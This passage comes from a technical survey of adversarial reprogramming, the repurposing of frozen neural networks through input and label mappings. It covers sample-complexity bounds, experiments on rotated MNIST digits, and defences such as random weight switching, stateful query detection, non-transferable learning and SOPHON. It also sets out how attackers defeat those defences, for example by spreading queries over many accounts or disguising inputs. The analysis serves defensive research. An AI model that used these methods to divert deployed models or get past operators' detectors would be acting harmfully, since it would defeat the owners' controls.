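For m inputs, let R(m) be the largest number of source-label patterns that the available input mappings can reach. Let H(m) be the largest number of ways in which the available label mappings can rename one of these patterns. The number of different answer lists that the outsider can produce on m inputs is then at most

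R(m) · H(m)

This number matters because an outsider with too many options will find one that fits the training examples by luck. If only a few answer lists are possible, a good fit is more likely to carry over to new inputs. Ye, Chen and Liu combine the product with a standard theorem from learning theory. Suppose the outsider picks the combination of mappings that makes the fewest mistakes on n random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new inputs exceeds that of the best available combination by at most

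4√6 · √( (ln R(2n) + ln H(2n) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

If the outsider's search does not find the best fit, this bound grows by the shortfall. The bound holds for any source network that returns labels from a finite list, because the proof relies only on counting patterns. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the penalties for flexibility in the two mappings add together.

H(m) counts only mappings of source labels that occur on the new-task inputs. With 1,000 ImageNet labels and ten new-task labels, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible mappings, which would add about 2,300 to the sum in the bound. If the source network assigns only twelve of its labels to the new-task inputs, the mappings add ln 10¹², or about 28. A source network with many labels is therefore not necessarily harder to reprogram from few examples.

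### The rate for additive programs

For additive programs on ReLU networks, R(m) has an explicit upper bound. A program with p adjustable entries is a point in p-dimensional space. For a given input, each first-layer neuron switches on or off as the program crosses a particular hyperplane in this space. With m inputs and q first-layer neurons, there are mq hyperplanes, which divide the space into cells. The number of cells grows no faster than (mq)^p.

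Within one cell, every first-layer neuron stays on or stays off for each input, so the inputs to the second layer are linear in the program. The second layer's neurons therefore divide the cell by further hyperplanes, and this repeats for each layer. A last set of hyperplanes separates the regions where different source labels have the highest score. With L hidden layers there are L + 1 rounds of division. To come within ε of the best available error, the outsider therefore needs at most about

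(p(L + 1) + D + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. D measures the flexibility of the label mapping and equals the number of source labels if the outsider can rename them freely.

This is an upper limit, so it does not prove that deeper networks are harder to reprogram. It also greatly overestimates the number of examples needed in practice. Ye, Chen and Liu give no numerical example, but their formulas can be applied to a two-layer network with 784 input pixels, 100 neurons and two source labels. Guaranteeing an error within 10 percentage points of the best, with 95% probability, would take about 350 million examples. Tsai and colleagues got useful results from about 930 examples with far larger programs.

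A text prompt is much less flexible by this measure. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows at most 50,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 216. With a fixed label mapping, the same guarantee would need about 2 million examples. That is still far too many to be practical, but it suggests why a short prompt is less likely than a full-image program to fit its examples by luck. This count applies to any model architecture, but not to prompts made of adjustable vectors, which can't be counted this way. The cell argument doesn't cover them either when the model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because transformers contain smooth functions.

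More flexibility can still help because it may allow a better program. Ye, Chen and Liu describe two recent designs. One adds parameters in the hope of lowering the remaining error, using a small convolutional network to produce a separate mask for each image. The other reduces the number of parameters by restricting the pattern to a low-rank matrix.

### A task that needs this many examples

Ye, Chen and Liu also prove that, in at least one case, no learning method can improve on the general form of the bound. They construct a task with a + b possible inputs, each of which has a hidden correct answer of 0 or 1. The input mapping can send each of the first a inputs to either of two source inputs, one labelled 0 and the other 1. Each of the other b inputs has its own source label, which the label mapping can rename 0 or 1. The outsider can therefore produce any combination of answers, and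 has to learn each input's answer separately.

Each training label is the input's correct answer with probability (1 + γ)/2 and the wrong one with probability (1 − γ)/2. Identifying the more common answer takes roughly 1/γ² examples of that input, but each input appears only about n/(a + b) times. If γ is about √((a + b)/n), the outsider gets a fixed share of the answers wrong. Each mistake adds γ to the excess error on that input, so the average excess error is also proportional to √((a + b)/n). The upper bound for this task scales the same way.

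The constants in the lower and upper bounds are far apart, though. With 20 hidden answers and 2,000 examples, the lower bound guarantees a worst-case excess error of only about 0.5 percentage points, while the upper bound allows 90. Ye, Chen and Liu say they have shown the bound to be tight only for this construction. The result does establish that flexibility in one mapping can't make up for what the outsider still has to learn about the other.

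### The error that more examples cannot remove

Even the best available combination of mappings may do worse than the best possible classifier for the new task. Ye, Chen and Liu divide this remaining error exactly into two parts. For a given input mapping, they are

- lost information: the error with the best conceivable renaming of the source labels, minus the lowest error any classifier could achieve
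- restricted relabelling: the error with the best permitted renaming, minus the error with the best conceivable one

The remaining error is the smallest sum of the two that any available input mapping achieves.

They illustrate this with 16 equally common inputs in eight pairs. The two inputs in each pair have opposite correct answers, and 10% of the observed labels are flipped, so no classifier can have an error below 10%. If the source network gives both inputs in a pair the same label, the outsider can only guess on that pair. If this happens in two pairs, the error on a quarter of the inputs rises from 10% to 50%, which adds 10 points to the overall error, all from lost information. If the network instead distinguishes all 16 inputs, but the permitted label mappings force a wrong answer on one input in each of two pairs, the error on an eighth of the inputs rises from 10% to 90%. This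 also adds 10 points overall, all from restricted relabelling.

The total error is 20% in both cases, but the outsider needs a better input mapping in the first and a more flexible label mapping in the second. Label mappings like the one by Cai and colleagues help in the second case because they can use several source labels for the same answer, which a one-to-one mapping cannot do.

### Parity of rotated digits

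Ye, Chen and Liu tested these ideas on six networks trained to read upright MNIST digits. Three were fully connected and three were small convolutional networks of a type called LeNet. All six had more than 97.6% accuracy on held-out digits. The new task was to tell whether a digit rotated by 90° is odd or even. The outsider saw only the network's label, a digit from 0 to 9.

The flexible input mapping could apply any of four rotations, including the one that turns the digit upright, while the restricted one did not rotate the image. The flexible label mapping could assign "odd" or "even" to each of the ten digits independently, while the restricted one could only split the digits at a threshold, such as "odd from 7 upwards". The researchers tried every combination on the training examples and picked the best. The table shows the error rate on 4,000 other images after training on 3,200.

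| Source network | Input mapping | Label mapping | Fully connected | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | image left alone | threshold | 0.4385 | 0.3960 |
| Trained | image left alone | free | 0.3980 | 0.3538 |
| Trained | four rotations | threshold | 0.3613 | 0.3352 |
| Trained | four rotations | free | 0.0098 | 0.0058 |
| Untrained | four rotations | free | 0.4355 | 0.5075 |

When both mappings were flexible, the error was already this low after 50 examples, and the search found the correct rotation in every run. The general bound guarantees an error within 10 points of the best only with more than 100,000 examples. When either mapping was restricted, more examples helped only a little. For the fully connected networks with free relabelling but no rotation, the error fell from 0.4416 with 50 examples to 0.3980 with 3,200.

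With four rotations and a threshold, the measured errors were 36% and 34%. If the network reads upright digits correctly, even the best threshold gets about 40% of them wrong, because odd and even digits alternate. The search must therefore have picked a different rotation, at which the network's misreadings happened to work better with a threshold. So when the label mapping is restricted, the input mapping that preserves the most information is not always the best one.

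This is an easy case of reprogramming because a network that can recognize digits already has the information needed to tell odd from even. The test confirms that both mappings matter, but it provides little evidence about tasks unlike the original one.

### Why the untrained networks failed here

The last row of the table seems to conflict with Englert and Lazić, who successfully reprogrammed untrained networks in 2022. Ye, Chen and Liu conclude that flexible mappings help "only when the frozen source already separates task-relevant structure". This conclusion fits their experiment but is too general, because their input mappings were far more limited than an additive program.

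The outsider could combine four rotations with 1,024 ways to relabel ten digits, for a total of 4,096 combinations. A full-image program for a network that takes 224 × 224 colour images has 150,528 adjustable numbers. Unlike the program in the theorem on random networks, a rotation only rearranges the pixels of each image and cannot silence the unhelpful neurons.

The untrained LeNet's error of 0.5075 is exactly what an outsider would get by always giving the less common answer; always giving the more common one would produce an error of 0.4925. The network most likely gave practically every image the same source label under all four rotations, which would mean that all the useful information was lost. Untrained networks had shown the same symptom in 2018. The untrained fully connected network did about 6 points better than always giving the more common answer, so its labels contained a little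 information.

The experiment used only one untrained network of each type. Optimising an additive program for those two networks would test more directly whether they lack something that only training can provide. For now, the two sets of results are compatible, since a random network may be useless to an attacker who has only four options but useful to one who can adjust 150,000 numbers.

### Lost information in the limit network

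The split between lost information and restricted relabelling also applies to the limit network for orthogonally separable data. Two source labels allow only a few renamings, and the outsider can use all of them, so restricted relabelling causes none of the loss. In the earlier example with 784 pixels and τ = 0.2, the 33 points that even the best program misses for a typical picture φ are therefore all due to lost information. For a random network with 100 neurons, the corresponding loss is about 5 points.

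If the outsider has to use the worse label mapping, the best program gives every image the same source label, so the split counts the entire 50% error as lost information. But the outsider chose this program only because of the bad mapping. The split is therefore most informative when the outsider can choose the label mapping freely.

Ye, Chen and Liu prove a similar split for source networks that return scores, though their bound on the number of examples does not carry over. On the limit network, the average loss over all directions falls from 37 to 30 points when the attacker sees scores and queries each image twice, as described earlier.

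The best program for the limit network is easier for the outsider to find, but it performs poorly. The network's output depends on the program only through two numbers, so p is effectively 2 instead of 784. In the earlier numerical example, this reduces the number of examples that guarantees an error within 10 points of the best from about 350 million to about 600,000.

### A kernel-based condition on the source network

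Chung and colleagues study which properties of the source network make reprogramming succeed. They approximate the reprogrammed model by its neural tangent kernel, which describes how very wide networks train. The kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients, and each gradient lists how the output responds to small changes in the trainable parameters. If two inputs have nearly the same gradient, training can hardly change the output for one without changing the output for the other in the same way.

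The kernel matrix contains these values for all pairs of training examples, and its smallest eigenvalue, λ, measures how well training can treat the examples separately. For two examples with gradients of length 1 and an inner product of 0.9, λ is 0.1. If the gradients are perpendicular, it is 1. Chung and colleagues prove that the average squared error on N training examples is at most

σ/(σ + λ) · ‖Y‖²/N

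where Y contains the correct answers and σ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If λ is nine times σ, the error is at most a tenth of what a model that always outputs zero would have.

Chung and colleagues require the smallest eigenvalue of the source network's kernel matrix, computed on its original training data, to be large. The same eigenvalue limits the error on both the original and new tasks, which would help explain why networks that do well on their original task often work well when reprogrammed. The argument assumes that the source network behaves like a kernel model and that the label mapping is linear. It also assumes either that the network's internal features respond strongly enough to changes in the new-task inputs, or that those inputs are similar enough to the original data, as measured by the network's kernel. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption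 about internal features cannot be checked in practice.

Chung and colleagues criticise earlier theories, including that of Englert and Lazić, for their strict conditions and rough approximations. But their guarantee does not cover additive programs. It contains the smallest eigenvalue of another matrix, which compares how the input mapping responds to its adjustable numbers on different inputs. An additive program changes every input in the same way, so this eigenvalue is zero as soon as there are two examples. The guarantee based on similarity to the original data also rarely applies, because one of its factors is zero whenever the original training set has more examples than labels, as it almost always does. In both cases, reprogramming may still work without the guarantee.

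The experiments are also ambiguous. Chung and colleagues made their source networks deeper, which increased the smallest eigenvalue, and expected the loss to fall on both tasks. They report that it did for VGG and ResNet but not for plain convolutional networks. Their CIFAR-10 results with the fully connected input layer do not fully support this. Over the first three depths, the reprogrammed ResNet's loss rose slightly from 1.49 to 1.54, while the plain convolutional network's loss fell from 2.00 to 1.77.

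With an additive program, the limit network's gradient for any input is a combination of v₁ and v₋₁, so the kernel matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero when there are three or more examples. In a random network, the gradients depend on which neurons are on and can point in as many independent directions as there are neurons or input coordinates, whichever is fewer.

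## Defences for deployed models, 2019–2026

Few operators have orthogonally separable data, so most would need another way to prevent reprogramming. Researchers have proposed many ways to restrict what outsiders can do with a model, but have rarely tested them against this attack. In 2022, *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* identified only one earlier defence against reprogramming, which switches at random between versions of a network. The paper added a second, which checks for suspicious series of queries. The other defences in this section target different kinds of misuse, though one of the attacks on them closely resembles reprogramming.

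### Switching between versions of the network

A program exploits particular weights, so an operator can make reprogramming harder by changing the weights between queries. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) divided a network into two blocks and trained several versions of each. For every input, a switch picks one version of each block at random. With ten versions per block, there are 100 possible networks, all trained for the original task, and an attacker has to find a weakness they share.

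The theorem on random networks suggests why this defence could work, since the adversarial program it constructs needs at least as many input coordinates as there are first-layer neurons. Ten interchangeable versions of a 100-neuron layer have 1,000 neurons in total, more than the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. A good program might still exist, but the theorem's construction would no longer produce it.

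Wang and colleagues tested the defence on a small CIFAR-10 classifier that they reprogrammed to read MNIST digits. The 2018 frame worked poorly on this network, which they attributed to a lack of adjustable parameters, so they used a larger input mapping that computes each value from a small patch of the digit, with separate weights at every position. Without a defence, accuracy on MNIST reached 90.5% with patches of 2 × 2 pixels and 95.1% with 3 × 3. They report that random switching reduced these figures significantly, while randomly dropping neurons or adding noise had less effect. Random switching lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 79.2% to 78.9% with ten versions per block and to 78.7% with thirty.

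The attacker in this test had white-box access, so the result does not show how well the defence works against query-only attacks. A query-only attacker could also submit each input several times and take the most common answer. This would help if the program works on most but not all versions, but it would multiply the number of queries.

### Detecting the search for a program

An attacker who can only query a model typically estimates gradients by submitting many slightly different copies of each input. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* tries to catch this with a detector originally designed for ordinary adversarial examples. A small network converts each query into 256 numbers, which the detector compares with those from the account's earlier queries. If the average distance to the 50 nearest is below a threshold, the operator blocks the account. The researchers chose the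 threshold so that a random stream of ImageNet photographs would cause false alarms on 0.1% of queries.

One detector, which stores past queries, was tested on attacks that reprogrammed AlexNet and ResNet-50 for two of the medical tasks from Tsai and colleagues, detecting eye damage and skin cancer. Its memory was cleared after each alarm, as if the attacker had opened a new account. The detector can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, and it raised 83% to 97% of this maximum.

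An attacker can use fewer queries by first optimising a program on another network whose weights are public, then adjusting it to the target. The table shows results for ResNet-50 with and without this first step, which used AlexNet.

| New task | Starting point | Queries | Alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye damage | none | 134,400 | 2,237 | 78.2% |
| Eye damage | program for AlexNet | 26,400 | 461 | 82.2% |
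| Skin cancer | none | 51,480 | 973 | 79.1% |
| Skin cancer | program for AlexNet | 8,580 | 144 | 80.4% |

The head start cut the number of accounts needed by a factor of about five to seven, and accuracy rose slightly. Still, needing 144 accounts is a considerable obstacle if each requires a payment card or an identity check.

The query counts in the first and third rows may be too low. The figure of 134,400 is 56 queries for each of the 2,400 test images, but the attack as described makes ten passes through 3,000 training images, which would take 1.68 million queries. At the same detection rate, the attacker would need about 28,000 accounts.

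The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it, and they assumed that the operator can store every query forever. The results also apply only to the search for a program. Once the attacker has one, the submitted images share only the frame, which covers about a fifth of each image in these experiments, so the detector might miss them. A low false-alarm rate on varied photographs also may not hold for a customer with a fixed camera, whose images may all look alike.

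Checking each input separately requires no memory of earlier queries, but *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* notes that this has proved difficult even for ordinary adversarial examples. A frame of coloured static would be easy to spot, but the hidden programs of 2018 looked like normal photographs. *AI Product Security* (2023), a primer for developers, recommends protecting the model's parameters, updating the model regularly and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. An update might break an existing program, but results from searches given a head start suggest that the attacker could repair it with far fewer queries than the original search took.

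### Returning less information

An operator can also return only the top label and withhold the scores that Tsai and colleagues' method needs to estimate gradients. This does not prevent reprogramming, since attackers who saw only labels in the 2018 text experiments still reached accuracies of 69% to 95%.

Reducing the number of labels is a weak defence, because Tsai and colleagues needed only five to reprogram a commercial content filter. Even a source network with two labels can sort inputs into ten classes if the attacker has four good programs that each answer a different yes-or-no question, since four answers have 16 combinations. Withholding scores also harms legitimate customers, for example those who use them to decide which cases a person should check.

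Elsayed and colleagues named diverted AI assistants among the risks in 2018, but detecting similar queries and restricting outputs are both hard to apply to language-model services. Customers who build products on these services often send the same long instructions with every request, so similar queries are normal. The product is also free text, so restricting outputs to a few labels would destroy it. An operator who wants to prevent unrelated use therefore has to judge what each request is for.

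### Training a model to fail on other data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained networks to do well on authorised data and badly on everything else. Their loss is

L_authorised − min(1, 0.1 · L_other · D)

The first term is the network's error on authorised data, L_other is its error on unauthorised data, and D measures how much the network's internal features differ between the two. Training lowers the first term and raises L_other and D, and the limit of 1 keeps the second part from dominating.

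A network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST-M, which consists of MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, also classified 97.0% of plain MNIST digits correctly. Non-transferable learning reduced this to 11.7%, while accuracy on MNIST-M fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. If the owner does not know which data to exclude, the method generates altered versions of the authorised data and uses them as the unauthorised set. This usually worked about as well, but a network trained on synthetic digits still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 60.4% after ordinary training.

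These tests used the same ten digits and the same labels, but an outsider who reprograms a network also chooses the label mapping. A network with low accuracy under the original labels might do well under different ones. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) describes a variant that trains the network to give the next label up on unauthorised data, so that it labels a 3 as a 4. If this training succeeds, an outsider can get a working classifier by subtracting one from each answer. As with Proposition 4, the protection fails once the attacker can choose the label mapping.

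Wang and colleagues also trained networks to work only on images with a faint authorised pattern. One network classified 98.5% of MNIST digits correctly with the pattern and 11.6% without it. The pattern is meant to authorise use of the network, but it also shows how much a fixed addition to the input can change what a network does. They left for future work the question of how easily someone could forge such a pattern.

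Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, defeated non-transferable learning by changing only the inputs. They trained a translator network to make unauthorised images look like authorised ones. A second network learned to tell the two apart, while the translator learned to fool it. A third network learned to recover the original image from the translation, which made the translator less likely to erase the object that determines the label. They also trained the translator to make the protected model classify translated images with the same confidence, and into the same mix of classes, as authorised images.

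With 1% of the authorised data, this attack raised accuracy on unauthorised images by up to 55.7 percentage points. It did up to 34.2 points better than earlier attacks that retrain the weights. The translator is an input mapping, as in reprogramming, but it is much more flexible than an additive program and leaves the task unchanged. Withholding scores would probably not stop the attack, because only the confidence signal needs them and the comparison of images does not use the protected model.

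Attackers with white-box access have more options. Xiang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that restored accuracy by retraining the model on slightly altered images from less than 10% of the authorised data. Hong and colleagues compared five protection methods under fifteen attacks that likewise adapt the model after its release, and judged the existing methods not robust enough.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

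In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to protect released models against people who fine-tune them for restricted tasks. Their method simulates such attempts during training by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the restricted task for up to 50 steps and measuring its performance along the way. It then changes the original weights so that the next simulated attempt does worse. These rounds alternate with normal training on the original task.

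Simply maximising the usual loss on the restricted task makes this training unstable, because the gradient grows as the model gets worse. If q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, Deng and colleagues instead minimise

−ln(1 − q)

The gradient with respect to the correct label's score then has size q, compared with 1 − q for the usual loss. When q has fallen to 0.01, the gradient's size is 0.01 instead of 0.99, so training can stabilise.

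In the main test, the original task was to classify photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and the restricted task was CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in percent, with 20 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 in each case.

| Starting model | Original task, before fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 62.7 |
| Ordinary | 99.6 | 84.8 |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2 | 84.4 |
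| SOPHON | 96.2 | 15.2 |

With a standard optimiser, fine-tuning almost completely removed the protection of non-transferable learning, while the SOPHON model's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. SOPHON's accuracy began to rise with optimisers that adapt their own step sizes, so Deng and colleagues continued for another 30 epochs. It reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, better than training from scratch, though it took about ten times as many epochs. SOPHON therefore delays an attacker but doesn't remove the benefit of starting from the released model.

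*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a simple example of illusory tamper resistance. In its experiment, an attacker retrains one layer of a news classifier built on a frozen language model. Retraining with a scale factor s at a learning rate of 0.1 is exactly equivalent to retraining with s = 1 at a rate of 0.1s². With s = 0.1, training is 100 times slower and the model seems hard to modify, but the attacker can undo the slowdown by raising the learning rate to 10. The success of adaptive optimisers against SOPHON is consistent with this explanation, although Deng and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

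SOPHON's tests do not show whether it would hinder reprogramming. Its simulated attackers change the model's weights, not its input. Small changes to the weights may fail to adapt a model to a new task even when an adversarial program can. SOPHON could be extended to simulate attackers who optimise programs, but its protection would then depend on how well the simulations covered the input mappings and new tasks that a real attacker might choose.

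### What the owner gives up

Non-transferable learning appears to reduce accuracy only slightly when the test images come from the same collection as the training images, but the loss is larger if the owner's own data change. The ordinary MNIST-M network correctly classified 80.0% of the digits that the US Postal Service had scanned from envelopes, without having trained on any of them. After non-transferable learning with generated data, it classified only 7.8% correctly. A model might lose accuracy in the same way when its owner's customers buy a new scanner, since the training removes features that work across different kinds of images.

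A model owner using SOPHON can choose how much to suppress. The loss above uses the restricted task's labels, so it could target guessing a person's race from a photograph and leave other face tasks intact. Another version needs only the images and suppresses all classification of faces. This broader version also removes abilities the owner may want later, but the narrower one requires knowing the forbidden task in advance.

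Protection through data geometry takes this loss of general features to an extreme. An owner who later wants to use the limit network's outputs for a second task has only the same two numbers as an attacker. However, Englert and Lazić's bound covers every additive program, which no experiment can do.

Random switching and query detection keep the general features, so they suit an operator offering a versatile model as a service. Switching requires training and storing additional versions, and detection occasionally raises false alarms. Neither helps once the weights are public, because anyone can then run a single fixed version without a detector. An owner who releases a model can only build protection into its weights, and the methods that do this either lose general features or, like SOPHON, require the owner to anticipate which tasks to block.
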